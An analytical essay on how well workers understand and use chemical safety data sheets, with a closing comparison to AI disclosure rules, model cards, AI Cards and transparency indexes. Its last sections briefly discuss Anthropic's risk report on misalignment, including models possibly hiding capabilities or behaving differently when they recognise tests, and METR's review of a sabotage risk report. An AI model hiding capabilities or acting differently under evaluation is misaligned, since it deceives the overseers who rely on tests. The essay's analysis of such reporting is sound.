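Workers don't always understand the skull symbol. Gungor (2023), in *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, asked 139 Turkish factory workers about 22 common safety signs. Their average score was 66.6%, but fewer than 40% understood the sign for toxic material. The signs were general workplace signs rather than GHS pictograms, so the design or the scoring may account for some of the difference.

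### Recognising a symbol and understanding a sheet

The Malaysian survey tested the same people on symbols and on data sheets. On average, they understood 69% of the symbols. To test them on data sheets, Ta and colleagues gave each person the label for one chemical and three data sheets, only one of which was for that chemical. The respondents had to find the right sheet and use it to answer questions on five subjects.

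| Subject | Correct answers from the right sheet |
|---|---|
| Health hazards | 44.4% |
| Spills | 41.9% |
| Storage | 40.6% |
| Protective clothing | 39.7% |
| Physical hazards | 34.1% |

These scores are well below the two-thirds typical of open-book tests, but the task was harder because the Malaysians could also fail by choosing the wrong sheet. If 60% had chosen correctly and then answered two-thirds of the questions correctly, the score would have been 40%, so the results are compatible with the earlier ones. They also suggest that matching the sheet to the container is a serious difficulty in itself, though the survey doesn't report how many people failed at that step.

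People can memorise the one fact a symbol conveys, but to use a sheet they must find several facts and apply them to a job. A worker who sees the skull and crossbones with "Toxic if inhaled" knows the air may be dangerous, but has to read the sheet to learn which respirator to wear. Workers who recognise every symbol could therefore still choose the wrong equipment. Boelhouwer and colleagues found that adding symbols to the sheet helped only in some conditions. About a third of the Malaysian respondents wanted more symbols and fewer words, and another third wanted the important points highlighted or listed briefly. The researchers preferred the second suggestion, because a sheet is meant to give detail.

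Miller's average of 71% combines both kinds of knowledge. Ten of the 39 questions she scored were about pictograms and related hazard information, and only five tested whether people could locate safety information. The average therefore does not measure how much of a data sheet Americans understand.

### Education, job level and training

In Malaysia, people with a degree understood 7.2 of the nine symbols on average, and those who had only finished secondary school understood 5.6. Managers averaged 6.9, supervisors 6.1 and workers 5.8. People who knew about the national labelling rules understood about one symbol more than those who did not. These advantages probably overlap, since managers are more likely to have degrees and to know the rules. Ta and colleagues thought it impossible to isolate the factors and analysed them one at a time. A multiple regression, which estimates the effect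 of each factor with the others held constant, would have separated them at least roughly.

Other studies found no effect of education, including the Zambian survey, Conklin's petrochemical study, and those by Miller and by Mehrifar and colleagues. Some had little chance of finding one. In Miller's sample, 83% had attended college, leaving few less-educated people for comparison. Mehrifar and colleagues analysed each Tehran hospital separately, with only 15 to 20 cleaners in each. According to Sathar and colleagues, the Zambian report did not present its participants' education clearly.

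General schooling is not enough. About 95% of the Turkish hospital staff had a university education, yet fewer than one in six understood the gas cylinder symbol. Taskingul and colleagues found that safety training made a significant difference to the staff's knowledge of symbols, but profession did not. This is plausible, because a nursing or medical degree doesn't necessarily cover chemical labels.

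Miller found no significant link between training and comprehension of labels and sheets, which surprised her. But everyone in her survey had received training, so she could compare kinds of training but not trained people with untrained ones. Her regression tables for the ability to recognise and use labels and sheets also mark two kinds of training as highly significant but give confidence intervals that include zero, and both can't be right. Her survey is therefore weak evidence on whether training helps.

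Experiments are better suited to this question because the researcher controls who learns what. Sathar and colleagues describe two by Lesch, who taught warning symbols to American volunteers recruited through newspapers. In the 2003 experiment, comprehension rose sharply, to 88% among younger participants and 68% among older ones. Training also helped in the 2008 experiment, but both age groups still got more than half the answers wrong. Employers therefore can't assume that a training session has worked without testing people afterwards.

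Differences in comprehension between groups can also come from unequal training. Among 115 farm workers in the Western Cape, men interpreted nine of ten pesticide pictograms better than women did. Rother attributed this partly to women missing out on training because they were assumed not to work with pesticides. She also found that the pictograms did not reflect how women were exposed.

Experience was among the strongest predictors of scores in Miller's survey. People with less than ten years of work experience scored lowest, and those who were often around chemicals scored higher. Miller wrote that older participants did better, but her regression shows higher scores for people in their twenties and thirties than for those in their forties. Both could be true, because the regression holds experience constant and older people usually have more of it.

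Workers' understanding may depend as much on the workplace as on the individual. In one Tehran hospital all 18 cleaners understood the explosion symbol, while in another only five of 15 did, although they had the same kind of job and answered the same questionnaire. The hospital groups are small, but the result resembles Conklin's finding that differences between workers in different countries were larger than differences between the sheets.

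### Why the samples may flatter the results

Miller recruited members of a commercial survey panel, who answer questions in return for gift cards, a prize draw or donations to charity. They are used to reading on a screen and filling in forms. Nobody supervised them, so they could have looked up answers, and nobody checked what they said about their work and training. A cleaner who reads little English would be unlikely to join such a panel, though Miller thought her results would apply to many American workplaces.

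Another problem is that the 71% average covers only the 422 people who finished the survey, out of 818 who responded. If the other 396 would have averaged 50%, the overall average would be about 61%. Some may have left because they were ineligible or bored. But people who find the questions difficult are also more likely to give up, so the true average is probably lower than 71%.

Face-to-face interviews reduce the reading problem, but employers can still refuse to take part. The South African team could replace any company that declined with the next on its list, and companies that agree probably take safety more seriously than those that refuse. More than 95% of the Malaysian respondents had at least finished secondary school, so that survey provides very little evidence about workers who can't read. The Turkish hospital survey had better coverage, because it tried to reach all 841 staff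 and 72% of them answered.

The age of the South African survey could have the opposite effect. GHS labels and sheets became compulsory in the country's workplaces only in September 2022, according to DHI's *GHS obligatory in South Africa*. The workers interviewed in 2003 had little chance to learn the newer symbols, so workers today may do better.

The surveys by Ta and colleagues and by Miller measured what people could explain or find on one occasion. They did not include the simulated task, observe how people handled a chemical, or test them again after a month or a year.

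## Whether workers use the sheets and whether injuries fall

A data sheet protects the worker who is meant to read it only if the employer keeps it where the worker can get it, the worker reads it, someone does the job differently as a result, and the change reduces harm. People often cite evidence for one of these steps as if it covered the others. Losses at each step also compound: if 80% of workers have access to a sheet, half of those read it, and a third of the readers change how they work, only about 13% of the workforce does anything differently.

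### Is the sheet there?

The fullest survey of American employers is more than thirty years old. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the results in *OSHA Action Needed to Improve Compliance With Hazard Communication Standard* (1991). It sent questionnaires to about 2,000 randomly selected employers in construction, manufacturing and personal services such as dry cleaning, hairdressing and car repair. It received 1,120 usable replies, a response rate of 77% after excluding firms that had closed or did not qualify.

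About half of the employers said they had received no data sheets. Some presumably had no hazardous chemicals, but many reported having materials on site that were probably hazardous. GAO suspected that others had received sheets without knowing what they were.

Among employers who had sheets, 52% broke at least one of three main requirements: keeping the sheets on file, labelling containers and training workers. The rate was 58% for employers with fewer than 20 staff and 20% for those with 500 or more. If half of all employers had sheets and 48% of those met all three requirements, only about a quarter of all employers fully complied. Employers reported their own compliance, so the true share may have been lower.

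OSHA's inspectors found violations at only 26% of the worksites they visited in fiscal 1989 and 1990. They chose sites because of accidents, complaints or dangerous industries, which may have raised the figure. But they seldom visited firms with fewer than ten workers, and in GAO's survey, 29% of small employers knew little or nothing about the rule, compared with about 2% of large ones.

Data sheets have almost certainly become more available. OSHA described them as standard business practice in its 2004 review, and the 2023 inspections in Europe found few missing. But in *Young workers' perceptions about occupational carcinogens*, 42.3% of respondents disagreed or were neutral when asked whether hazard information was accessible to them, as did 53.5% of those in retail and sales. The question was about hazard information in general, and a neutral answer doesn't necessarily mean the information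 was missing.

A missing sheet can have serious consequences. OSHA's review describes an accident at BLSR Operating in Texas, where two truck drivers were unloading waste from gas condensate tanks. Nobody had given them the required sheet, and the tanks had no hazard labels. The vapour ignited, killing three workers and seriously burning four.

### Does anyone read it?

Researchers know much less about whether workers read the sheets. The 2008 review *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* called awareness and use "suboptimal" in the workplaces studied. Fagotto and Fung, in Issues in Science and Technology, wrote that workers tend to consult a sheet only after an injury or illness. They gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because, as they pointed out, people who have handled a substance for years without trouble tend to assume it is safe and so have little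 reason to look it up.

Some workers don't know what the sheet is for. *Knowledge, practices, and self-reported health outcomes related to chemical use and safety* surveyed 145 beauty salon workers in Polokwane, South Africa. It found that 50.3% had no training on the data sheet and 94% did not know how to handle the chemicals they used. Only 10% had any formal training for their work, so if the others learned about the sheet, they probably did so informally. Someone who has never been shown a sheet is unlikely to look for one, though the survey did not measure how often workers opened them.

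GAO surveyed employers, not workers. Of those who received sheets, 55% said that all or almost all were too technical for the typical employee, and about 32% said the same about management. The number of sheets is another obstacle. Half of the large employers that appeared to comply with the rule had 250 or more, while half of the small ones had eight or fewer. A machine operator won't read 250 data sheets, so in a large company the safety staff have to do it.

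In 2004, OSHA described safety data sheets as reference documents, with much of their content written for the professionals who choose ventilation, gloves and medical treatment. Low readership among workers would then matter less, as long as someone else reads the sheet and acts on it.

### Do employers change anything?

Fagotto and Fung argued that employers were among the main users of the sheets. Disclosure had helped workers protect themselves less than hoped, partly because the sheets were hard to understand. Even workers who understood them might be unable to find a safer job or demand more pay for the risk. Employers decide what to buy, and may want to avoid lawsuits and the cost of accidents. If a company switches from solvent-based to water-based paint, all its painters benefit, even if they never read a sheet.

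Their main evidence was GAO's *Employers' Experiences in Complying With the Hazard Communication Standard* (1992), which used the same survey but looked mostly at employers who appeared to comply. About 30% of these employers said they had replaced a hazardous chemical with a less hazardous one because of information on a data sheet. Over 56% reported a "great" or "very great" improvement in the availability of hazard information, and a similar share reported this much improvement in management's awareness of hazards.

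Fagotto and Fung rounded the 30% up to a third and applied it to employers in general, but it describes only the employers who appeared to comply, about a quarter of those surveyed. If no one else made such a switch, the overall share would be about 7%. If the non-compliant employers who had sheets switched just as often, it would be about 15%. That is still a lot of workplaces, and more than anyone has shown for changes workers made on their own after reading a sheet.

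Another weakness of the survey is that GAO did not check whether the new products were safer. A chemical that nobody has tested for cancer may carry no cancer warning, so a buyer who compares two sheets could choose the less studied product and end up with the more dangerous one. OSHA called comparing products before a purchase one of the sheets' most important uses, but acknowledged that information on long-term health effects may be limited.

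Employers also have less reason to act on slow diseases than on burns. A worker who develops cancer twenty years after an exposure may well have changed jobs, and the earlier employer may never bear the cost. Fagotto and Fung conceded that many employers would substitute a safer product only if it was not too expensive. They looked to unions to provide some of the pressure to switch. Unions in the steel, petrochemical and car industries had urged employers to use safer chemicals, but only 13% of American workers belonged to a union. Where there is a union, workers' right to see the sheet may still matter a great deal, because a single safety representative who reads it can press for a change that protects the whole plant.

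Without a union, a worker who reads about a danger may have to raise it alone. In the survey of young workers, about 62% said they felt comfortable enough to refuse unsafe work.

ECHA also gives employers the central role, stating that they and their safety staff should use the sheets for risk assessment, but this is not evidence that they do. The agency's 2027 inspections should give some idea of how often the recommended measures are in place. It will be harder to show that the sheet was the reason, since an employer may have installed the ventilation years before receiving the sheet.

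A correct sheet can fail to change practice, as it did before an accident at a paper mill in Pennington, Alabama. The manufacturer's sheet for sodium hydrosulfide warned that the chemical gives off hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, on contact with acid, and advised keeping large spills out of sewers. At the mill, some of the chemical drained into a sewer to which sulfuric acid had been added, and the gas killed two contractors. According to OSHA's review, federal investigators found that the contractors had too little training to understand the hazard.

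### Do injuries and illnesses fall?

In GAO's 1992 report, about 17% of employers believed that the Hazard Communication Standard had reduced injuries, and 16% believed that it had reduced illnesses. Only about 1% thought it had increased injuries, and most saw no effect. GAO did not compare these opinions with injury records. The "no effect" answers are also weak evidence, because a small garage that has one chemical injury every ten years would need decades of records to notice if the rule halved that rate.

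The British trials of computer-based data sheets are among the few studies that measured exposure. Exposure fell in both trials, but everyone received some kind of sheet, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from having a sheet rather than from practice or from knowing that researchers were watching.

Following a data sheet helps workers only if its advice is right. OSHA's 2004 review describes a university researcher who spilled one to several drops of dimethylmercury on her latex glove. She was wearing latex, as the data sheet recommended. Later tests showed that the chemical passes through latex almost instantly, and she died ten months after the spill.

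In another case, an explosion killed five workers at Napp Technologies in New Jersey, where the emergency response was planned using only the data sheets. One ingredient's sheet said to use large amounts of water on a fire, while another's said not to use water.

These cases show that bad sheets can contribute to deaths, but not how often. OSHA also looked at reports up to the end of 2003 by the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The board criticised data sheets in several reports, but never named an inaccurate sheet as a root or contributing cause. Accident reports can't show whether sheets prevent more accidents than they contribute to, because they don't cover the accidents that were prevented.

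### The forecast for the 2012 rule

When OSHA adopted the GHS format in 2012, it forecast that the change would prevent 43 deaths and 521 injuries and illnesses a year. The US Department of Labor's press release gave the number of injuries and illnesses as 585. Both forecasts estimate what the revision would add to the existing system of sheets, labels and training, not the benefit of having data sheets in the first place.

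| Annual forecast | $ million |
|---|---|
| Health and safety benefits | 250 |
| Cost reductions and productivity gains | 507 |
| Costs | −201 |
| Net benefit | 556 |

The economic case for the rule did not depend on preventing injuries, because the estimated net benefit would still have been $306 million a year without any health benefits. OSHA stated that the estimates were for information only and that it had not based its decision on them.

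Nearly half of the forecast cost, $95.4 million a year, was for teaching employees the new symbols and format. Reclassifying chemicals and revising the sheets and labels came to $22.5 million. Training was also the larger expense in OSHA's estimate for extending the original rule beyond manufacturing, which GAO reviewed. It made up 69% of the first-year cost, compared with 9% for the data sheets.

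OSHA forecast in 2012 that 43 deaths a year would be prevented. It does not appear to have published a comparison with what happened afterwards, and no independent check seems to be available.

### Why cause and effect are hard to establish

The predicted effect is small compared with the workforce. OSHA said the 2012 rule covered over 43 million workers in more than five million workplaces, so the forecast amounts to one death prevented per million workers and one injury or illness prevented per 9,600 workplaces. If, for illustration, the country had 50,000 chemical injuries and illnesses a year, preventing 521 would lower the total by about 1%, and a slight change in employment could hide that drop completely.

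The 2012 rule applied across the country, so researchers can't compare similar workplaces with and without it. The original rule allows a better comparison because it covered manufacturing from 1985 and other industries only from 1988. A researcher could compare the change in factories' injury rates over those years with the change on building sites. But factories and building sites have different hazards, and some states already had their own right-to-know laws. Three years is also too short for most occupational cancers to appear.

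Diseases that take years to appear complicate any such study. Someone who falls ill today may have inhaled the cause in the 1990s, while working for a different employer with an older version of the sheet. Over the same decades, OSHA set separate exposure limits for substances such as benzene and lead, and companies changed their equipment and products for reasons unrelated to the sheets. The latest revision of the rule will make the effect of the 2012 revision even harder to isolate.

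Better information could increase recorded illness even while actual illness falls. Fagotto and Fung reported that data sheets had helped sick workers trace their illness to a chemical, get better treatment and claim compensation. A worker who would once have blamed a rash on the weather may now report it as an occupational illness.

A trial that measured exposure would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could randomly assign companies to keep their usual sheets or to add a one-page version for workers, then measure the level of a chemical in the air or in workers' urine. Results would come in months instead of decades. The trial couldn't show whether having a sheet reduces exposure, though, because employers can't lawfully withhold the sheets from a comparison group.

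### What citations measure

OSHA's citation counts are the most regularly published statistics on the hazard communication standard, which is always among the most cited. It had 3,010 violations in fiscal 2025, second to fall protection (Safety+Health, *OSHA reveals final 'Top 10' data for FY 2025*, 2026). It was second again in fiscal 2026, with a preliminary count of 1,961 (Occupational Health & Safety, *OSHA Releases Top 10 Most-Cited Workplace Safety Standards*, 2026).

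That is a drop of 35%, but preliminary counts tend to grow, so comparing it with the preliminary 2025 figure of 2,546 gives a fairer estimate of 23%. The drop may reflect fewer inspections rather than better compliance by employers. Citations fell in all ten of the most-cited categories, and Occupational Health & Safety's *National COSH Names Annual Dirty Dozen Employers* (2026) reports complaints from safety advocates that federal enforcement is declining. The same caution applies to the longer decline since fiscal 2003, when OSHA issued over 7,000 of these citations.

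Safety+Health's *OSHA's Top 10* breaks down the preliminary count for 2025.

| Requirement | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written hazard communication programme | 895 | 35% |
| Training | 646 | 25% |
| Sheets kept and accessible to workers | 309 | 12% |
| Labels on workplace containers | 236 | 9% |
| Having or obtaining a sheet | 185 | 7% |
| Everything else | 275 | 11% |

Fewer than one in five of these citations were for missing or inaccessible sheets. The most common violation was a missing or inadequate written programme, which an inspector can establish without speaking to a worker. OSHA noted in 2004 that most citations are not about accuracy, so the count is very weak evidence of whether the sheets are correct. An employer could pass an inspection with a full set of misleading sheets that nobody reads.

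The most-cited industries were roofing, stone cutting, masonry, machine shops and hotels. Chemicals are not the main business in any of them, so managers may not think the rule applies to them. J. J. Keller's *Small employers rack up the most HazCom violations* (2026) reports that employers with fewer than 20 staff received the most citations in fiscal 2025. Firms of that size made up 91% of employers in the industries GAO surveyed, so the citation count alone proves little. GAO's compliance rates are better evidence that small employers have more trouble with the rule.

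The 3,010 citations amount to about one for every 1,700 of the five million workplaces. Even if only 5% of workplaces were breaking the rule, a tenth of the rate GAO found among employers with sheets, there would be 250,000 violators. The number of citations therefore depends heavily on how many inspectors there are and where they go. Local priorities also affect it. Minnesota OSHA, a state agency that enforces its own right-to-know rule alongside the federal standard, recorded 475 hazard communication citations in fiscal 2025, more than twice as many as for any other standard on its list.

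## What AI developers must disclose, what they publish and what readers understand

A chemical supplier must send its data sheet to the employer, who must make it accessible to workers. AI developers in Europe and the United States are also legally required to disclose information, but mainly to regulators, business customers and the general public. For workers affected by an AI system, the main European and American laws require only a brief notice, which doesn't have to mention any hazard.

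### Duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for systems that count as high-risk because of how organisations use them. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also tell companies that build the model into their own systems about its capabilities and limitations. These duties, in Article 53, took effect for new models in August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

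A company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model depends on what its supplier tells it, much like a paint maker that buys its solvents. But the paint maker gets a safety data sheet with sixteen sections in a fixed order, while annexes to the AI Act list minimum contents for documentation without prescribing a layout.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives providers who sign it a Model Documentation Form. The form covers general information, model properties, distribution, use, training, data, computing resources and energy consumption. It marks which items are for the AI Office, which for national authorities and which for companies building on the model, so these readers see different selections. The ANSI committee also assigned intended readers to each section of the data sheet, but anyone who received the sheet got all of it. The form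 has no section on hazards. Providers of models with what the Act calls systemic risk report on that risk separately to the AI Office.

High-risk systems include software that employers use to screen job applicants, allocate tasks or monitor staff. Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider must give the deployer, in this case the employer, concise and clear instructions for use that are "comprehensible to deployers". The instructions must state the system's purpose and accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and the measures for human oversight. They are the closest European counterpart to a safety data sheet in content. The employer must follow them and assign oversight to competent, trained people, but Article 13 gives other workers no right to read them.

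Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it, under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. The notice to a warehouse worker doesn't have to mention that the software may misjudge people who work slowly because of a disability, even if the employer's instructions for use include that warning.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for these duties on employment software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

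Many workers who use AI fall outside these rules. An employee who drafts letters with a general-purpose chatbot is generally not using a high-risk system, so the employer receives no Article 13 instructions and does not have to give notice under Article 26. The American chemical rule similarly exempts consumer products that workers use no more heavily than a consumer would. The gap may be much larger for chatbots, because people can use the same product to write a birthday message at home and a safety procedure at work.

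Providers of high-risk systems must also write technical documentation for the authorities. Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024) analysed this duty in *AI Cards* before the final text appeared. They expected providers to have trouble documenting systems that contain other companies' models or data, because the details they need may be confidential. They noted that some risks emerge only once an organisation uses the system. A provider must also update the documentation after a "substantial modification", but it was unclear what counts as one.

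Chemical manufacturers, like AI providers, can't foresee every use of their products, but a solvent stays the same after delivery. An AI provider can change the model behind a product after an employer buys it, so a document that was correct at purchase may no longer describe the system.

### Duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report that includes the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't set a format, and developers may put the information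 in a system card.

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, which excludes nearly everything that a data sheet covers. For example, an AI assistant might tell a laboratory researcher that latex gloves would stop dimethylmercury, as the data sheet in the fatal 1990s accident did. That advice could kill one person, but the developer would not have to mention that kind of danger in its summary.

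SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Similarly, whoever prepares a chemical data sheet must note on it when they omit an ingredient's name. But American chemical workers also have the right to ask for the withheld information in order to choose protective equipment, and SB 53 includes no equivalent right.

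Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

How far these laws bind a company depends partly on what the company writes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over Anthropic's compliance framework, which the company keeps alongside its own safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's record, said the framework is weaker than that policy and objected that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. The state laws may not last in their present form, since Anthropic also shared a draft federal bill that would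 have overridden significant parts of state law.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Fixed format | Do workers receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation, general-purpose models | Model provider | Authorities, on request | Contents only | No |
| EU information for downstream providers | Model provider | Companies building on the model | Contents only | No |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Providers who sign the code | Authorities; companies building on the model | Yes, but voluntary | No |
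| EU instructions for use | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer, often an employer | Contents only | Only if the employer passes them on |
| EU workplace notice | Employer | Affected workers and their representatives | No | Yes |
| SB 53 transparency report | Frontier developer | The public | Contents only | No, but they can look it up |
| RAISE Act safety protocol | Large developer | The public | Contents only | No, but they can look it up |

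Researchers have proposed similar audiences for disclosure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report risks, incidents and safeguards to governments, independent experts and other developers. These recipients do not include employers or their workers. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, and only governments would receive details of training.

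This division makes sense for the dangers Kolt and colleagues had in mind. A government can act on evidence that a model helps people make biological weapons, but an office manager can do little about it, and publishing the details might help people who want to make such weapons. The division makes less sense for a system that produces false information or assesses certain employees inaccurately, because the people working with it can check its output or challenge its decisions.

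### From short cards to long reports

AI documentation formats, like chemical safety data sheets, began as voluntary proposals. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with a datasheet on their characteristics and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a questionnaire about a dataset's composition, collection and maintenance. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, meant to be one or two pages long. IBM researchers proposed fact sheets the same year, modelled on the declarations of conformity that suppliers make in other industries.

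Many variants followed. Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues (2024), in *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 39 proposals and classified their intended readers.

| Intended reader | Share |
|---|---|
| Developers | 61% |
| Decision makers | 16% |
| Compliance officers | 13% |
| End users | 11% |

Early chemical data sheets had the same bias towards specialists. The percentages are approximate because the review's selection figures are inconsistent. Excluding 21 of the initial 48 studies should leave 27, but the review reports 32 before adding seven more. A modest error would not change the ranking. Only one proposal dealt with usage rather than data, models or whole systems, and Arnold and colleagues considered that kind of document the most relevant to end users.

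The proposals covered seven subjects on average, but one dataset format had 31. Writers had to fill in 78% of the formats by hand. Arnold and colleagues reported that people were very reluctant to use the formats, partly because gathering the information is tedious and partly because they doubt that the result works as intended.

System cards, which developers publish when they release a model, describe test results and safeguards at greater length. Some companies now also publish risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including two unreleased ones. It runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's staff used the more capable unreleased model heavily, so they were the workers closest to the hazard.

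The report's longest argument concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight numbered claims rather than a list of hazards. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The report then lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and behave differently in them.

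These claims support an overall rating, which Anthropic raised from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The rating describes risk, whereas a chemical's classification describes hazard. "Fatal if swallowed" remains true if the storeroom lock breaks, but a rating of "low" may no longer hold if a safeguard fails, so readers need to know which safeguards it assumes.

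The wording is also harder to read than a hazard statement. One claim's heading, "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", scores grade 15.8 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, while the standard warning about organ damage from repeated exposure scores 8.4. A single heading can't represent 186 pages, and the formula doesn't account for jargon, but a reader needs to know what "pervasive" means here to follow the rest of the argument.

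The formats differ in what they cover as well as in length.

| | Chemical data sheet | Original model card | AI Card | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One product | One trained model | One use of a system | The company's models on a given date |
| Length | Most had at least four pages by 2004 | One or two pages | A summary card | 186 pages |
| Headings | Sixteen, compulsory | Nine, suggested | Nine, suggested | The company's own |
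| Statement of danger | Fixed phrase from published criteria | Free text on ethical considerations and caveats | Likelihood, severity and remaining risk | Overall rating with a long argument |

An employer who wants to know whether an AI tool is safe for payroll work would learn little from the risk report. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as misalignment and help with biological or chemical weapons, not ordinary errors such as invented facts.

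### AI Cards: a short summary that software can read

Golpayegani and colleagues designed AI Cards to summarise the technical documentation for readers who are not AI experts. Each card describes one intended use of a system, because the same component can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Its nine sections are:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | Version, main AI techniques, provider and developer |
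| 2. Intended use | Domain, purpose, capability, deployer and the people subject to the output |
| 3. Key components | Models, datasets and software, with links to their own documentation |
| 4. Data processing | Whether the system handles personal data, and which kinds |
| 5. Human involvement | Who uses the system or is subject to it, whether they know, and what control they have |
| 6. Risk profile | Likelihood, severity and remaining risk; safeguards |
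| 7. Quality | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, shown in a chart |
| 8. Pre-determined changes | Planned changes, their frequency and their effect on risk |
| 9. Regulations and certification | Laws, standards and codes that the system follows |

Section 5 of the card records whether the people who operate an AI system, and the people subject to its decisions, can opt out of its output, challenge it, correct it or reverse it afterwards. An employee may belong to either group or both. Chemical safety data sheets have no equivalent section, because chemicals don't make decisions about people. Section 5 may be the most useful part of the card for a worker whose shifts depend on scheduling software.

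The card also exists as structured data, which software can search and update. A buyer could retrieve every system that lacks a certain safeguard, or compare several products automatically. Structured data would avoid some of the errors that Grill and colleagues observed when language models extracted information from chemical sheets, but it would not correct entries that the provider got wrong.

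To demonstrate the format, the researchers filled in a card for Proctify, an illustrative system that watches students through a webcam during online exams and alerts an instructor to suspicious behaviour. In their example, the provider had found that the system was less accurate for students with darker skin and gave more false alarms for students who wear glasses. It also had higher rates of both false alarms and missed detections for students whose health conditions affect their facial behaviour. Instructors might also trust the alarms too readily.

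The visual card summarises the risks without giving these details, which the machine-readable version can record. A student who wears glasses could therefore see a rating for risks to fundamental rights without learning that glasses make a false alarm more likely. An instructor might also miss this good reason to check the recording before accusing anyone. A chemical sheet that rated "health" but left out "Toxic if swallowed" would have the same weakness.

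### What the transparency index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an academic audit, and the broadest one of what AI developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40.69 points, and the companies fell into three groups.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
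| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about the risks of their models or the steps they take to reduce those risks. A comparable chemical data sheet would leave section 2 (hazard identification) and the precautions blank.

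The total score is a poor guide to how well a company describes hazards. Only ten of the 100 indicators are in the groups on a model's risks and their mitigation, so a company that scored nothing in those groups could still get 90 points. A few other indicators, including those on risk thresholds and on safeguards in the company's products, also concern hazards, but most cover matters such as training data, water consumption, the organisation chart and the number of users. The 2023 and 2024 editions also scored companies on whether a layperson could understand the listed risks. The five risk indicators in the 2025 edition cover the list of risks, the evaluation, whether outsiders could reproduce it and who else tested the model, but not whether a layperson could understand any of it.

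Like the results of the European inspections of data sheets, the index's scores are hard to compare over time. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Much of the rise came from a new method that let companies publish new information in reports written for the index. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies such as xAI, so part of the fall may have come from stricter indicators and the lower scores of the added companies.

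New entrants can't fully explain the decline, because several returning companies also lost points. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had once published. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained among the top three.

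A company's score partly reflects how much effort it put into taking part. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports, and the index team wrote the other six from public information. The seven that wrote their own scored considerably higher. The models assessed were Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and others of that period, so the results are weak evidence about documents for the models on sale in December 2026.

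Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers. Business customers may be demanding the information, just as chemical buyers once demanded sheets even for floor mats. But the index includes only four such companies, so the difference could have other causes.

Most of the companies published test results, but outsiders often could not check them. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being more capable, and readers of a system card cannot tell how much of a score is due to that training.

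Smaller developers often leave parts of the model card empty. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers completed the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The limitations section is the closest thing on the card to a hazard section, so warnings are among the information most likely to be missing. Readers of a blank section also can't tell whether the developer looked for problems and found none or never looked. A chemical supplier that finds no relevant information has to say so on the safety data sheet.

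### METR's checks on Anthropic

The index records whether a company discloses information, not whether that information is correct. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI risks, has examined the reasoning in several of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found the report's evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

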